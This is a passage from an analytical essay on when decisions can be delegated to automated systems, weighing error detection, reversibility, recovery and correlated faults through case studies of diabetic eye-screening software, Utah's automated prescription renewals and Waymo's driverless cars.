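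The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, left this article unchanged but postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. For the uses on this list, they now begin on 2 December 2027.

Without weights, the Commission can consider combinations that a points system would miss, such as a moderate harm that nobody can opt out of. But the result is also harder to predict, because two careful officials could reach different conclusions from the same facts.

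### Which properties can make up for others

Easy recovery can make up for weak error detection before an action, provided that someone notices the mistake afterwards. An online shop can let an AI agent change product descriptions without review if customers and staff soon report mistakes and one click restores the old text. Checking every change first would take more work than correcting the few that are wrong.

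The ability to reverse an error helps only if someone notices the error. In the earlier two-system example, reviewers catch only 20% of System A's errors. Making repairs free would reduce its cost per decision from 16.04 to 16.00, while raising detection to 50% would reduce it to 10.10. A company in this position should invest in detecting errors before investing in a better way to undo them.

Automatic recovery is an exception. If a bank's system wrongly blocks a card and the block lapses after 24 hours, the customer can use the card again even if no employee learns of the mistake. Spending limits also work without anyone noticing a mistake.

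Passing doubtful cases to a person can also make up for weak error detection, but not for errors the system makes confidently. Those errors need an outside check, such as a fixed rule or a second person who hasn't seen the system's answer.

Correlated errors are the hardest weakness to offset, because they can disable the other safeguards. Suppose a company's staff can correct 200 wrong decisions a day and usually see five, so recovery looks quick and easy. If a shared fault then produces 10,000 wrong decisions in one day, the last customers wait 50 days for a correction. The company based its estimate of recovery on isolated errors, so the estimate does not apply to correlated ones.

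### Three real delegations

The table shows how the five properties apply to three systems that already make decisions about people's health or safety, and what would probably happen without those systems.

| | Diabetic eye screening | Prescription renewals in Utah | Waymo's driverless cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does anyone notice errors in time? | Wrong referrals, yes; missed disease, often not | Sometimes, if a pharmacist or patient spots the problem | Seldom before a crash |
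| Can anyone undo them? | A referral, yes; lost sight, often not | The prescription, yes; harm from the drug, not always | No |
| What does recovery take? | An extra appointment, or later treatment | A phone call, or hospital care | Medical care, and a change to every car |
| Does the system signal doubt? | It rejects poor images | It can refer a case to a doctor | A car can slow down or stop, if it recognises the problem |
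| Do errors happen together? | The same software may miss the same patient again | One wrong rule affects every patient it covers | The cars share one driving system |
| What happens otherwise? | Many people go unscreened | Some people run out of medicine | People drive, and have more injury crashes |

Diabetes can damage the retina long before a person notices any loss of sight. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the eyes in an ordinary doctor's surgery. It refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another screening in 12 months, without needing a specialist to interpret the images. In the main trial, Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) found that it detected about 87% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 91% of the others.

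Suppose 100 people out of 1,000 have the disease. At those rates, the software finds 87 of them and misses 13. It also refers about 84 people who don't have it. Each of those errors takes up an appointment, but the specialist will soon discover it. The 13 missed cases are harder to detect because those people aren't referred. The disease usually progresses slowly enough that finding it at the next screening would still help, but the same software may miss it again. Having a person read a sample of the cleared images would show how often the software misses the disease.

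The software does poorly if judged on detection alone, so the case for it depends on how many people would otherwise see a specialist. Wolf and colleagues (2024) measured this in a randomised trial with 164 young people with diabetes. Everyone offered the software at their clinic completed the eye examination, compared with 22% of those referred to a specialist in the usual way. Of the patients the software referred, 64% then saw a specialist.

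If those rates held for the 1,000 people above, 56 of the 100 with the disease would reach a specialist through the software, compared with 22 through ordinary referral. Adults may keep more appointments than the young people in the trial did. But ordinary referral would need an attendance rate of 56% to match the software, even if specialists never missed a case. Where attendance is lower than that, delegation is the better choice despite the unnoticed errors.

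The evidence for Utah's trial is thinner. In January 2026 the state began letting a system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. According to Politico's report that month, the trial covered about 190 common medicines and excluded drugs such as those for pain and ADHD. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, after which the system could act alone.

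Renewing a prescription is a narrower decision than making a diagnosis, because a doctor has already chosen the drug. The main danger is that something has changed since then, such as the patient's kidney function or other prescriptions. A renewal that overlooks the change looks the same as a sound one. A pharmacist may catch a conflict between two drugs but not a missing blood test.

Doctronic told the state that its treatment plans matched doctors' in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. But planning treatment is a different task from renewing prescriptions, and agreement with a doctor does not prove that either was right. The 250 reviewed renewals are more relevant. If the doctors found no error in a class, the state could be 95% sure that the error rate was below about 1.2%, which could still mean up to about 1,200 errors in 100,000 renewals. The reviewing doctors may also miss some errors,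 as the earlier experiments on automation bias suggest.

Whether this is good enough depends on the medicine. If a wrong renewal does little harm and running out is dangerous, the system could reasonably act alone after such a review. For a drug that needs regular blood tests, requiring a recent result before each renewal would be safer. Renewing for 30 days at a time would also limit the harm from an unnoticed error.

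### Waymo and the unfavourable score

Waymo's cars do badly on several properties. Nobody can undo a crash, there is no driver in the car to catch a mistake, and the cars all share one driving system. A strict minimum on reversibility, or the weakest-property rule, would bar them from driving without a person ready to take over.

Yet Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Waymo has an interest in the result, but the difference is large.

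The figure is weaker evidence about deaths. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so at the national rate we would expect only about three over this distance, too few for a reliable comparison.

The cars' shared weakness became visible in November 2026, when several of them entered a construction closure on a California freeway and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. According to Fortune, the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. The cars continued to carry passengers on city streets.

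An average over 270 million miles can hide a fault that appears only at freeway closures. The response suited the problem because it withdrew the delegation only where the cars had failed.

Waymo also issued two safety recalls that month, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). Until engineers find a fix they can send to every car, the whole fleet keeps the fault, and the only remedy is to restrict where or how the cars drive.

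### When caution has victims

Supporters of delegation object that caution also hurts people. If human drivers injure more people than driverless cars do, every trip a regulator moves back to a human driver raises the expected number of injuries. These victims are harder to identify than those of a faulty machine, because nobody can say which crashes a driverless car would have avoided.

The objection is right that any test should apply to people as well. A crash caused by a human driver is just as permanent as one caused by software. Irreversibility is a reason to want fewer crashes, whoever is driving, but it isn't a reason to prefer either driver.

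Weighing these properties separately can also count the same weakness twice. Detection, reversibility and easy recovery matter because they reduce harm. If a study measures harm directly, as Waymo's injury figures do, the result already includes the errors that nobody caught and the damage that nobody could undo. A diagnostic accuracy score like MAI-DxO's doesn't measure harm, so double counting is much less of a concern there until someone measures what happens to patients.

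Correlation is different because a record of harm leaves out disasters that haven't happened yet. Suppose human drivers would have 1,000 injury crashes a year on certain roads and driverless cars would have 180, but a faulty update could cause 10,000 extra in one day. The driverless cars are still better on average if the chance of such an update is below 8.2% a year. But to be 95% sure of that from experience alone, we would need 35 years without such an update.

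Engineers can answer part of this question sooner. If the company releases each update to a tenth of the cars and waits before continuing, the same fault would cause about 1,000 extra injury crashes instead of 10,000. The cars would then be safer on average unless the chance of such a fault exceeded 82% a year. A regulator who worries about shared faults can therefore keep most of the safety gain by requiring staged updates and a tested way to stop the fleet.

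The comparison must also use how people will perform once the system is in place. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an AI system that decides when it can identify the best option and otherwise leaves the choice to a worker. The worker has less reason to prepare, because the effort will often be wasted. In one version of the model, if the worker's preferred option is worth 80% as much to the organisation as the best one, the organisation is better off with no AI unless the system finds the best option more than 75% of the time. The model assumes that workers respond strongly to this incentive, but conscientious ones may not.

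The objection sometimes fails because people do no worse than the system. Michigan's review reversed a much smaller share of the fraud findings that investigators had worked on than of those the computer had made alone. The two groups may have contained different cases, but the results give no reason to think that keeping investigators involved would have created more victims.

A poor result on one property should therefore not rule out a system if it has a long record of causing less harm than the people it replaces, those people have the same weakness or a worse one, and the harm a shared fault could cause is limited. Waymo's city driving comes close to meeting these conditions for injuries. Its freeway driving did not in November, because the cars had just shown a shared fault and nobody knew how extensive it was.

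If the cars are safer than human drivers on freeways too, the suspension does harm that grows with every week it lasts. A short pause to find and correct the fault is easy to justify because it produces information needed for the decision, but a long one requires evidence that the cars are more dangerous on freeways than the drivers who replace them.
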